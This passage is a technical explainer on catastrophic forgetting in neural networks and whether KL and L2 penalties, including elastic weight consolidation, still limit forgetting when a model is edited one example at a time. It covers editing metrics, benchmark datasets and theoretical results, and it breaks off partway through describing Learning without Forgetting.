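# Catastrophic forgetting, and whether KL and L2 penalties still work when a model is edited one example at a time

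## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what does it mean to edit a model on one example?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data. A network that has learned task A and then trains only on task B often becomes bad at A, even where one network could have handled both. The problem is central to continual learning, the training of one network on a sequence of tasks or datasets, usually without full access to the earlier data. It also arises in model editing, a younger field that aims to change a trained model's answer to a chosen input while leaving its other answers unchanged. A common defence in continual learning is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network departs from its earlier state. The published evidence is mixed on whether such a penalty still protects a model that is corrected one example at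 a time.

### Why learning one thing can damage another

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, a program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Each output depends on many weights that also affect other outputs, so a step that corrects one output also shifts others.

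This sharing does little harm as long as the training data contain examples of both A and B. A step that damages A raises the loss on A's examples, and later steps repair the damage. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that forgetting does not occur when the tasks are mixed in this way, because training can optimise the weights for all of them jointly. When only B's examples remain, the loss has no term for A, so training changes the weights that A depends on whenever that helps with B.

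A little calculus shows which old abilities are at risk. Write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the losses on the two tasks and $\eta$ for the size of a step. One small step on B changes the loss on A by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B .$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and A improves along with B. If they point in opposing directions, A's loss rises. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this on language models by sorting questions by whether a model could already answer them, training the model on the ones it got wrong, and then retesting it on the ones it had got right. The model learned the new facts but forgot some of the old ones, mainly on questions whose gradients most strongly opposed those of the new material.

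The approximation holds only for small steps. For longer runs, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes training as movement through a landscape with one dimension per weight. The network moves from a point that suits the old patterns to one that suits the new patterns but may be useless for the old ones. The landscape also has what French calls "weight cliffs", where even a short move wrecks earlier learning, so the distance the weights have moved is an imperfect measure of how much the network has forgotten.

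The term goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), who taught a network the 17 addition facts involving one and then the 17 involving two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of training on the twos, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff (1990) found similar collapses in networks of several sizes and types. Researchers generally credit these two papers with drawing attention to the problem.

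The word "catastrophic" contrasts this forgetting with that of people, who forget old word pairs gradually as they learn new ones. A network that scores zero on old material may still retain some of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, found that a network that seemed to have completely forgotten what it first learned could often relearn it very quickly. Later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

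Much larger networks still forget. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Alibaba's language model Qwen3 went through several rounds of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). In the baseline run, training on medical exam questions cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 32.5 percentage points. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models during training to locate the damage. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, it was concentrated in the output embeddings (the weights that score each possible next word or word fragment) of words and fragments that were rare in the new text.

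### Two ways to hold a network in place

The obvious remedy is replay, which means continuing to mix old examples in with the new ones. Replay needs the old data, which Han and colleagues note is often unavailable to anyone who has only the finished model. KL and L2 penalties instead use a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model.

An L2 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the squared distance between the new weights and the reference model's weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare a penalty of this kind to a spring that anchors the weights to the earlier solution. A KL penalty applies to the model's outputs rather than its weights. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and grows as the model's output probabilities on chosen inputs depart from the reference model's. Computing it therefore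 requires some inputs on which to compare the two models, while a plain L2 penalty requires only the old weights.

### Changing one answer

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained in 2019, which might still name Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken office. Retraining the model from scratch to fix one answer would be far too expensive. An editor is a method that takes the model, the question and the desired answer, and returns a model with slightly different behaviour.

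| Question | Role | Answer before | Answer after a good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Edited input | Theresa May | Boris Johnson |
| Who is the UK PM? | Rephrasing | Theresa May | Boris Johnson |
| What team does Messi play for? | Irrelevant input | Whatever the model said | The same as before |

Reliability is the share of edits after which the model immediately gives the desired answer to the edited input. Generality is how far the edit also changes the answers to rephrasings, so that a question about "the UK PM" also gets the answer Johnson. Mitchell and colleagues combine the two into one score, edit success, which is the average accuracy over the edited input and its rephrasings. A middling score can mean that many edits failed, or that they worked on the edited input but not on its rephrasings.

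Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves answers to irrelevant inputs unchanged. An input is irrelevant if the edit should not change its correct answer. Relevant inputs include more than the edited question and its rephrasings. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, point out that the edit about Johnson should also change the answer to "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM". Some irrelevant inputs are also closer to the edit than a question about Messi. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, give the example of an edit about the president of the United States, which should not change the model's answer about the British prime minister. An editor that leaves answers about football unchanged may still wrongly change answers about other heads of government.

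Edit retention is the share of past edits that the final model still answers as edited. Suppose the next correction concerns Messi's club. The football question is now the edited input, and the answer about the prime minister is something to protect. With $f_t$ for the model after the $t$-th edit $(x_t, y_t)$ and $T$ edits in all, the measures that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, use for reliability and retention differ only in which model sits the test:

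$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f_t(x_t)=y_t], \qquad \text{edit retention} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f_T(x_t)=y_t].$$

An editor can score a perfect 1 on the first and close to 0 on the second if each edit succeeds but later edits undo it.

Drawdown is the loss of accuracy on other data after an edit. For models that generate free text, it is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a passage. In the running example, drawdown is the fall in the share of other questions the model gets right after it has learned about Johnson. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines drawdown as one minus the ratio of accuracy after editing to accuracy before. Huang and colleagues report the ratio itself on a sample of the training data and on the test data, and call the results the training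 and test retain rates. A test retain rate of 0.97 is a drawdown of 0.03.

Drawdown is usually used to measure locality, but it does so only loosely, because it misses edits that change one wrong answer to another. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) give an example in which they corrected a model's answer about the president of Mexico, and the model then gave the new president's name as the vice president's too. This was a failure of locality, but the model had already been wrong about the vice president, so the drawdown on that question was zero. Such cases can be common when the model is weak to begin with, and the question-answering model that Huang and colleagues started from got only 23.1% of test questions right. Accuracy ratios can even rise above 1 when an edit turns more wrong answers right than right answers wrong.

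Two stricter measures avoid this. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how often the edited model gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong, and call this retain accuracy. They argue that it matters in production, where people may have extensively analysed and tested a model's existing predictions. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) define locality by the KL divergence between the original and edited models' output probabilities on unrelated inputs, which detects a shift even when the top answer stays the same. A KL penalty reduces much the same quantity, so it should look best on this measure.

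Terminology varies across papers, and the same word can mean different things. De Cao and colleagues use "reliability" for updating a fact without affecting the rest, which includes locality, and "generality" for an editor's ability to work on models that were not trained to be editable. They use "consistency" for what others call generality. Other papers often call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

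### Task sequences and single edits

Both settings involve new training and a risk to old abilities. They differ in almost everything else.

| | Task sequence | Single edit |
|---|---|---|
| Data in one step | Thousands of examples or more | One input and its desired output |
| What is new | Usually another task | A correction within a task the model already does |
| Relation to the old answers | Mostly an addition to them | Contradicts one of them |
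| Usual standard | Average accuracy over the tasks | The edit takes and every other answer stays |

A single edit trains a model on one sentence, which is far less data than Kirkpatrick and colleagues used when they trained a program on a series of Atari games. They began to protect what the program had learned about a game only after it had played at least 20 million frames of that game.

The content differs too. In another of their task sequences, the network recognises handwritten digits, with the pixels of every image shuffled in a new fixed order for each task. The second task doesn't contradict the first, and a large enough network can learn both. But an edit is made because the model's current answer is unwanted. The reference model still gives that answer, Theresa May, so any penalty that keeps the new model close to it works to some degree against the correction.

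Continual learning research normally measures success with averages. Backward transfer, for instance, measures how learning new tasks has changed performance on earlier ones, and the forgetting measure is the gap between a task's best accuracy and its final accuracy. A drop of one percentage point would be an excellent result on either measure. But in a model that people consult on 10,000 settled questions, the same drop means that fixing one mistake has caused 100 new ones.

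The boundary between continual learning and editing is not sharp. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* trained language models on many facts at once, as in continual learning, but the models had previously got those facts wrong, as in editing. Mazzia and colleagues distinguish the two by task, with continual learning allowing a model to take on new tasks and editing staying within what the model was first trained to do.

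### One edit, a batch, or a long series

Published results on editing come from several protocols, and a score under one is weak evidence of how a method would score under another. In the simplest protocol, the isolated edit, the experimenter applies one edit to a fresh copy of the original model, tests it, and discards the copy before the next case. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) calls this a common protocol. Because each copy receives only one edit, damage cannot build up across edits, and edit retention has no meaning.

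Batch editing makes many edits to a model in a single operation. The editor in Mitchell and colleagues (2021) computes a weight change for each edit separately, then adds the changes together. The edits can interfere with one another, but no edit overwrites an earlier one because they are all applied at once.

Sequential editing is many single edits in a row, each applied to the model the last one produced. Huang and colleagues let the model answer a stream of examples and call the editor only when the current model gets one wrong:

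$$f_t = \begin{cases} f_{t-1} & \text{if } f_{t-1}(x_t) = y_t,\\ \mathrm{Edit}(f_{t-1}, x_t, y_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A hybrid also exists, which *EMSEdit* (2025) lists as sequential batch editing: divide the edits into groups and apply the groups one after another.

Sequential editing is closest to what the owner of a deployed model would need, and small harms matter far more in it because they accumulate. Suppose each edit spoils a random one in a thousand of the answers that are still correct. The damage would be hard to notice after one edit, but after a thousand edits only about 37% of the originally correct answers would be left. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) defines specificity by how closely the model after each step matches the model from the step before. This measure can miss accumulated damage, because a model can change little at each step and still drift far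 from the original.

### FEVER, zsRE and the claim

Experiments on editing repeatedly use two datasets. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset of the same name, which contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, then marked each one as supported, refuted or undecidable based on the evidence in Wikipedia. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced zsRE, which contains more than 30 million examples built from question templates. Each kind of fact has about ten wordings, such as "What is x's job?" and "What did x do for a living?" for a person's occupation.

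Editing papers mostly use the versions that De Cao and colleagues prepared. Their version of FEVER has only two labels, true and false. Both tasks are closed-book, so the model is given the claim or question without supporting text and must rely on what is stored in its weights. Rephrasings come from machine translation into another language and back.

zsRE is more sensitive to damage than FEVER. On FEVER, a model's confidence can shift a lot before its answer flips from true to false. On zsRE, the model generates the answer word by word, and De Cao and colleagues observed that a slight change in the weights may replace it altogether. Good locality on FEVER is therefore weaker evidence that an edit did little damage than good locality on zsRE.

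The edits also vary between papers. De Cao and colleagues flipped the model's verdict on FEVER claims and, for zsRE, chose one of the model's lower-ranked answers as the target. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) chose FEVER labels at random with equal probability, so the target in about half of those edits was the answer the model already gave. Huang and colleagues corrected mistakes the model had actually made, which is closer to how people would use an editor.

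Huang and colleagues also question the standard remedies most directly. They describe sequential editing as a new variant of continual learning that handles one example at a time and stays on the original task, and they warn that existing continual learning methods may not work for it. Their example is the KL and L2 penalties, which they write "can hardly maintain models accuracy on irrelevant inputs" in model editing. They cite De Cao and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues, and their own experiments, which include a KL penalty but no L2 penalty.

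## Why does penalising changes to the weights reduce forgetting?

A plain L2 penalty uses only the weights learned on the old task. It still reduces forgetting because those weights are near a minimum of the old loss, where small changes raise the loss only slightly. Changing some weights raises the old loss more than changing others, but a plain penalty restrains them all equally. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, instead penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance to the old task.

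### The old loss near its minimum

Write $\theta_A^*$ for the weights at the end of training on task A, and $\delta$ for the change that later training makes to them. If the change is small, the old loss rises by approximately

$$L_A(\theta_A^*+\delta)-L_A(\theta_A^*)\approx\nabla L_A\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

Here $H$ is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, of the old loss. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. If training on A reached a minimum, the slope there is about zero in every direction and the first term drops out:

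$$\text{forgetting}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

The first small step on a new task barely harms performance on the old one. The harm grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the harm.

Forgetting also depends on the direction in which the weights move. Every curvature matrix has perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the loss curves independently. If the curvature along the $k$-th eigenvector is $h_k$ and the weights move a distance $c_k$ along it, the forgetting is $\tfrac12\sum_k h_k c_k^2$. A long move along a nearly flat direction can therefore cause much less forgetting than a short move along a sharply curved one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that many different settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so they expect to find a good solution for task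 B near the solution for task A.

Penalising the distance the weights move limits forgetting because forgetting is at most $\tfrac12 h_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $\delta$ is the change in the weights and $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. Anything that keeps the weights close to their previous values also keeps this bound low.

The approximation can fail if training on A stopped short of a minimum, because the linear term is then still there. It also fails beyond one of French's "weight cliffs". A third weakness matters more for editing: $L_A$ is an average over the old examples, and its slope can be zero while the slopes for individual examples are not. A small change to the weights can then improve some old answers and spoil others without changing the average.

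### What a plain L2 penalty assumes

Ideally, training on B would minimise $L_B+L_A$, which near the old weights is $L_B+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ plus a constant. With a plain L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, it minimises

$$L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_A^*\rVert^2 .$$

The two match if $H$ is $\lambda$ times the identity matrix, so using the plain penalty amounts to assuming that the old loss curves equally in all directions. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) likewise describes plain L2 as the special case of EWC in which the old data have equal variance in every direction.

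A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this assumption can increase forgetting. Both weights start at zero, and the new task requires $a+b=2$. The old loss is $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$, so the old task is a hundred times more sensitive to $a$ than to $b$.

| Rule for choosing the new weights | $a$ | $b$ | Distance moved | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest plain L2 move | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 50.5 |
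| Smallest curvature-weighted move | 0.0198 | 1.980 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The weight changes in both rows solve the new task. The second moves the weights 40% further but does about a twenty-fifth of the damage to the old task, because nearly all of the movement is in the weight that the old task hardly uses.

A stronger plain penalty can match the low forgetting of the weighted one, but the model then learns much less of the new task. Suppose that the new loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$, which allows the model to solve the new task only partly. Minimising this loss plus the plain penalty gives $a=b=2/(2+\lambda)$. Reducing the old loss to 1.98, as the weighted penalty does, requires $\lambda=8.1$. The sum $a+b$ is then only 0.396, about a fifth of the 2 needed to solve the new task fully.

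At a minimum, $\nabla L_B(\theta)=-\lambda\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the weights. Each weight therefore moves in proportion to the gradient of the new loss with respect to that weight, and how the movement is divided among the weights doesn't depend on the old task.

### From Bayes' rule to elastic weight consolidation

EWC replaces the single strength $\lambda$ with an estimate of the curvature of the old task's loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive EWC from probability theory by treating the weights as unknown and asking how plausible each setting is given the data.

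The starting point is Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks, $D_A$ and $D_B$, are independent given the weights, then

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B).$$

The first term on the right is the new loss with its sign reversed, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term, the old posterior, contains everything that task A contributes and now serves as the prior for task B. No information has been lost so far, so anyone who could compute the old posterior could discard the old data and still find the weights that best suit both tasks.

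Nobody can compute it for a large network, so the next step is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the old posterior with a Gaussian centred on $\theta_A^*$:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx\text{constant}+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top P\,(\theta-\theta_A^*).$$

This is the quadratic approximation of forgetting again, with the precision matrix $P$ as the curvature. It ignores all terms of the old loss beyond second order and every other good solution to task A, including any that would have been easier to reconcile with task B.

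EWC then sets $P$ to the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities react to a small change in each weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose it because it equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, takes little compute since it needs only first derivatives, and never implies negative curvature. A penalty with negative curvature would shrink as the weights moved away from their task A values. The equality with the second derivative depends on the model's probabilities matching the real frequencies of the labels, so using the Fisher information leaves out whatever the model still gets wrong about task A.

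The last approximation is the most drastic. For a model with a million weights, the full matrix has a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the million on the diagonal, one per weight, which gives the final loss:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}=L_B(\theta_A^*+\delta)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(F_1\delta_1^2+F_2\delta_2^2+\dots\right).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$, and $F_i$ is that weight's entry on the diagonal. The strict Bayesian argument has no adjustable $\lambda$, but in practice people tune $\lambda$ to set how much the old task counts relative to the new one. For a third task, the method either adds a second penalty of the same form or merges the two into one, which works because a sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic.

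Keeping only the diagonal ignores how a change in one weight can offset a change in another. Suppose the old loss is $50(a+b)^2$, which depends only on the sum of the weights, and a new task requires $a=1$. A penalty using the full matrix moves $b$ to $-1$, which keeps both the sum and the old loss at zero. The diagonal entries are 100 for both weights, so EWC's diagonal penalty leaves $b$ at zero and the old loss rises to 50, just as it would with plain L2.

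Real networks can come close to this extreme. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator small enough for them to compute the full matrix. It was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The error of the diagonal version, as a fraction of the size of the whole matrix, was nearly 1.0 at every noise level. A matrix of zeros would score exactly 1. The diagonal may lose less in other kinds of network.

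### Different versions of the Fisher information

The definition of the Fisher information contains two averages:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]\quad\text{at }\theta=\theta_A^* .$$

The outer average is over old inputs, and the inner average is over labels drawn from the model's own predictions rather than the true labels. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, notes that the original EWC paper does not explain how to compute these averages and that later papers rarely describe their method. The post compares five versions of the calculation that are in use. The accuracies below are for a network that learned the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset as five tasks of two classes each, with the best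 penalty strength for each version.

| Version | Old examples | Gradients that it squares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All | One for every possible label, weighted by the model's probability | 84.9% |
| Exact on a sample | 500 | The same | 84.6% |
| Sampled label | All | One per example, for a label drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8% |
| Empirical Fisher | All | One per example, for the true label | 83.3% |
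| Batched empirical | All | One per batch of examples, after adding up their gradients | 83.4% |
| No penalty | None | None | 69.5% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points or more, so the ranking of the versions is much less certain than their lead over no penalty. The versions differ more clearly in the penalty strength $\lambda$ they need. On an easier sequence of handwritten digits, all five reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Copying $\lambda$ from a paper into a program that uses a different version can therefore give a penalty that does almost nothing or one that freezes the network. The batched version is probably the most common, because two popular code libraries use it. It adds gradients before squaring them, so opposite gradients from two examples can cancel out and make a weight look unimportant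 when it matters to both.

The empirical Fisher has a different meaning from the exact one, as Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows by deriving it without any reference to curvature. Suppose the aim is to keep the loss on every old example unchanged. If $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on example $n$, that loss changes by about $g_n\cdot\delta$, and the average squared change over $N$ examples is

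$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(g_n\cdot\delta)^2=\delta^\top F_{\text{emp}}\,\delta ,$$

where $F_{\text{emp}}$ is the full empirical Fisher matrix. This penalty also catches changes that help one old example and hurt another, which the average loss misses. For editing, that is an advantage over true curvature.

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) identified a drawback of using the empirical Fisher with classifiers. When the model is confident and correct on an example, its gradient is close to zero, so the example adds almost nothing to the penalty. With two possible labels and a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ on the right one, the contribution scales with $2\varepsilon^2$. An answer that the model gives with 99% confidence therefore counts a hundredth as much as one that it gives with 90%. For the exact Fisher, the factor is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$,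 and the more confident answer counts about a ninth as much. The model's gradients are largest on the examples it gets wrong, including any with incorrect labels. When Wiest flipped some of the labels in a small network's training data, the flipped examples dominated the empirical Fisher.

Some of this neglect is justified, because the loss on a confident answer is flat nearby and the answer's score has to drop further before the model's answer changes. But EWC computes its weighting once, at the old weights, and the penalty does very little to stop a long run of training from moving the model out of the flat region. To correct this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the model's scores while computing the Fisher. Wiest instead divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient, which raised accuracy on a sequence of image tasks by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence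 interval 0.9 to 3.1). On a sequence of language tasks, the corrected and uncorrected versions performed about the same, so there is little evidence yet that this flaw is what limits EWC in language models.

### A theorem for two tasks

Li and colleagues worked out exactly what a plain L2 penalty can achieve in a simple case, two linear regression tasks with $n$ examples each. The learner fits the first task by least squares to get weights $w^{(1)}$, discards the data, and then computes

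$$w^{(2)}=\arg\min_w\;\frac1n\lVert y^{(2)}-X^{(2)}w\rVert^2+\mu\lVert w-w^{(1)}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $X^{(2)}$ and $y^{(2)}$ are the inputs and labels of the second task and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty.

The theorem rests on four assumptions. First, the inputs are fixed and only the labels are random. Second, a single set of weights $w^*$ is optimal for both tasks. Third, the labels are the predictions of $w^*$ plus independent noise, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both tasks. Fourth, the curvature matrices of the two tasks share their eigenvectors, so the analysis can treat each direction separately. Along direction $i$, the eigenvalue is $h_i$ for the old task and $k_i$ for the new one.

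Forgetting is the rise in the first task's expected loss between $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$. What remains of the total excess loss is intransigence. It consists mainly of the failure to fit the second task, plus whatever error the first fit already had. If the old data say something about every direction, so that all $h_i$ are positive, the expected values are

$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac{k_i\,(h_i-k_i-2\mu)}{(k_i+\mu)^2},\qquad
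\text{intransigence}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[\sum_i\frac{k_i\,(k_i+\mu^2/h_i)}{(k_i+\mu)^2}+r\right],$$

where $r$ is the number of directions. Directions that the old data leave undetermined add no forgetting. They do add a further term to the intransigence, which grows with $\mu$ because the penalty holds the weights at an arbitrary starting value.

Without a penalty, each direction contributes $h_i/k_i-1$ to the first sum. Forgetting is therefore worst where the loss is steep for the old task and nearly flat for the new one. The new data barely constrain the weights in such a direction, so noise in the new labels can move them enough to raise the loss on the old task. Where the loss is steeper for the new task, the contribution is negative, and training on the new data improves performance on the old task.

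A stronger penalty reduces forgetting but raises intransigence, so no single setting minimises both. The total excess loss in direction $i$ is smallest when $\mu=h_i$, the old task's curvature in that direction. A penalty that uses the full curvature matrix has this ideal strength in every direction. In linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic, such a penalty reproduces the old loss and is as good as keeping the old data. A plain penalty uses the same $\mu$ in every direction, so it is too weak in some and too strong in others.

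How bad this gets depends on how dissimilar the tasks are. One of Li and colleagues' examples has two directions, with eigenvalues of 1 and $1/n^2$ for the old task and $1/n$ in both for the new one. Putting $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=1$ into the formulas gives these values:

| Penalty | Forgetting | Intransigence | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |
| Plain L2, $\mu=0.0001$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
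| Plain L2, $\mu=0.01$ | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Matched to the old curvature | −0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The penalty should be strong in the first direction, because the old task depends on it and the new data barely determine it. It should be weak in the second, where the old data left the weight almost random and a strong penalty would preserve the error. The second row shows the best plain penalty for this problem, and its excess loss is still 2,500 times that of the matched penalty. More data don't reduce the total excess loss, which stays near a half however large $n$ becomes.

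Most pairs of tasks are less extreme. Li and colleagues simulated three pairs of tasks using a model with 200 weights. On the most similar pair, training without a penalty did about as well as training on both datasets together. On a less similar pair, training without a penalty failed, but a well-tuned L2 penalty still did about as well as joint training. On the most dissimilar pair, no L2 penalty strength was enough to match joint training.

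Of the theorem's assumptions, the shared $w^*$ matters most for model editing. It means that a single model could do both tasks perfectly, so all the forgetting in the theorem comes from noise and missing information. An edit contradicts something the old model learned, so some conflict would remain even with unlimited data.

### More memory and more tasks

*Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, a later paper by Li, Wu and Braverman, extends the theorem to random inputs and to penalties that store only the $k$ most useful directions of the old curvature. Storing more directions reduces the excess loss until the method matches joint training. But for any small $k$ there is a pair of tasks on which every such penalty fails. The old task depends equally on $k+1$ perpendicular directions, the new data barely determine any of them, and the penalty can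 protect only $k$. A network that stores many unrelated facts could plausibly be in this position, though the proof covers only regression.

Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, study a sequence of $T$ tasks whose optimal weights can differ, each drawn at random around a common mean. They penalise changes from the weights after the previous task, so the reference point moves with each task. They prove that the best fixed penalty strength grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks, as $T/\ln T$. Noise and task-specific differences affect the weights at each step, and a stronger penalty averages these effects over more tasks. If the optimal weights vary between tasks and the strength stays fixed as tasks are added, the average loss eventually rises with each new task. As a rule of thumb, they suggest tuning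 the penalty on 10 tasks and multiplying it by 100 for 1,000 tasks. The same scaling appeared in a small neural network trained on handwritten digits.

This matters for long series of edits, because a penalty strength that looks right after ten edits may be far too weak after a thousand. The theory doesn't cover that case directly, because it assumes that the number of examples per task grows in proportion to the number of weights, and a single edit has one example for millions or billions of weights.

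Changing the step size can also have much the same effect as an L2 penalty. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, in networks wide enough to behave like linear models, adding an L2 penalty is equivalent to training without one and changing the step size over time. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) finds that, in linear regression, taking a fixed number of steps per task with a step size that shrinks as $\ln T/T$ does almost as well as the best L2 penalty. Experiments that compare training with and without an L2 penalty are therefore partly comparing step sizes, and an unpenalised baseline that takes small steps may already have most of the protection against forgetting.

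Karpel and Soudry also compare plain L2 with other diagonal penalties, in a model where the inputs vary equally in all directions and old curvature therefore gives no reason to treat the weights differently. Even there, plain L2 is the best diagonal penalty only if every weight has to move the same distance from its starting value. If only a few weights have to move and there are fewer examples than weights, the loss under plain L2 can be arbitrarily many times larger than under the best diagonal penalty. That penalty is weak on the weights that must change for the new task and strong on the rest, so choosing it requires knowing in advance which weights must change. The Fisher information on old data can't identify them, because it measures only which weights matter for the old task.

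## Why does penalising changes to the outputs reduce forgetting?

A model that gives the same outputs as before on every old input has forgotten nothing, no matter how much its weights have changed. A KL penalty therefore limits changes to the outputs rather than the weights, so nobody has to work out which weights matter. In the earlier example, the old loss is $50(a+b)^2$ and a new task requires $a=1$. A penalty on changes to the output $a+b$ lets $b$ move to $-1$, which preserves performance on the old task, whereas EWC's diagonal penalty left $b$ at zero.

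A KL penalty directly constrains only the answers to the inputs used to compare the two models. It protects other answers only to the extent that they depend on the weights in the same way.

### Measuring a change in the outputs

For a given input, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the new model gives to it. The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

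$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

It is zero if the two models agree on every probability and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose that the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.6}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1}\approx 0.108-0.081+0=0.027\text{ nats}.$$

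The most probable answer is the same in both models, so a test of only the top answer shows no change, but a KL penalty already discourages the change in probabilities. Training with the penalty minimises the new loss plus $\lambda$ times the average divergence over the chosen inputs. A language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so its penalty combines the divergences at all the positions in a text.

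### The two directions

Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula gives a different number, 0.029 nats in this example. The two values are close here but can be far apart when the outputs change a lot. In the next table, the reference model assigns probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% to three answers.

| What the new model does | New probabilities | $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{new})$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{reference})$ |
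|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly drops an answer that the reference model often gave | 97%, 1%, 2% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Often gives an answer that the reference model rarely gave | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |

Methods designed to prevent forgetting mostly use $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{new})$, which averages over the reference model's answers and so penalises the new model for losing any of them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, normally uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{reference})$, because training already generates answers from the new model. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also uses the second form, in an experiment close to editing that taught language models such as BERT the invented word "blorked". At each update, the penalty compared the old and new models on 100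 sentences drawn from a pool of 10,000 from Wikipedia and a collection of books.

### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, introduced an output penalty for adding new classes to an image classifier whose original training images are no longer available. The network has a set of shared weights and a separate output layer for each task. The method has four steps:

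1. Run the old network on every image of the new task and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes.
2. Add an output layer for the new classes, with random weights.
3. Train only this new layer until it stops improving.
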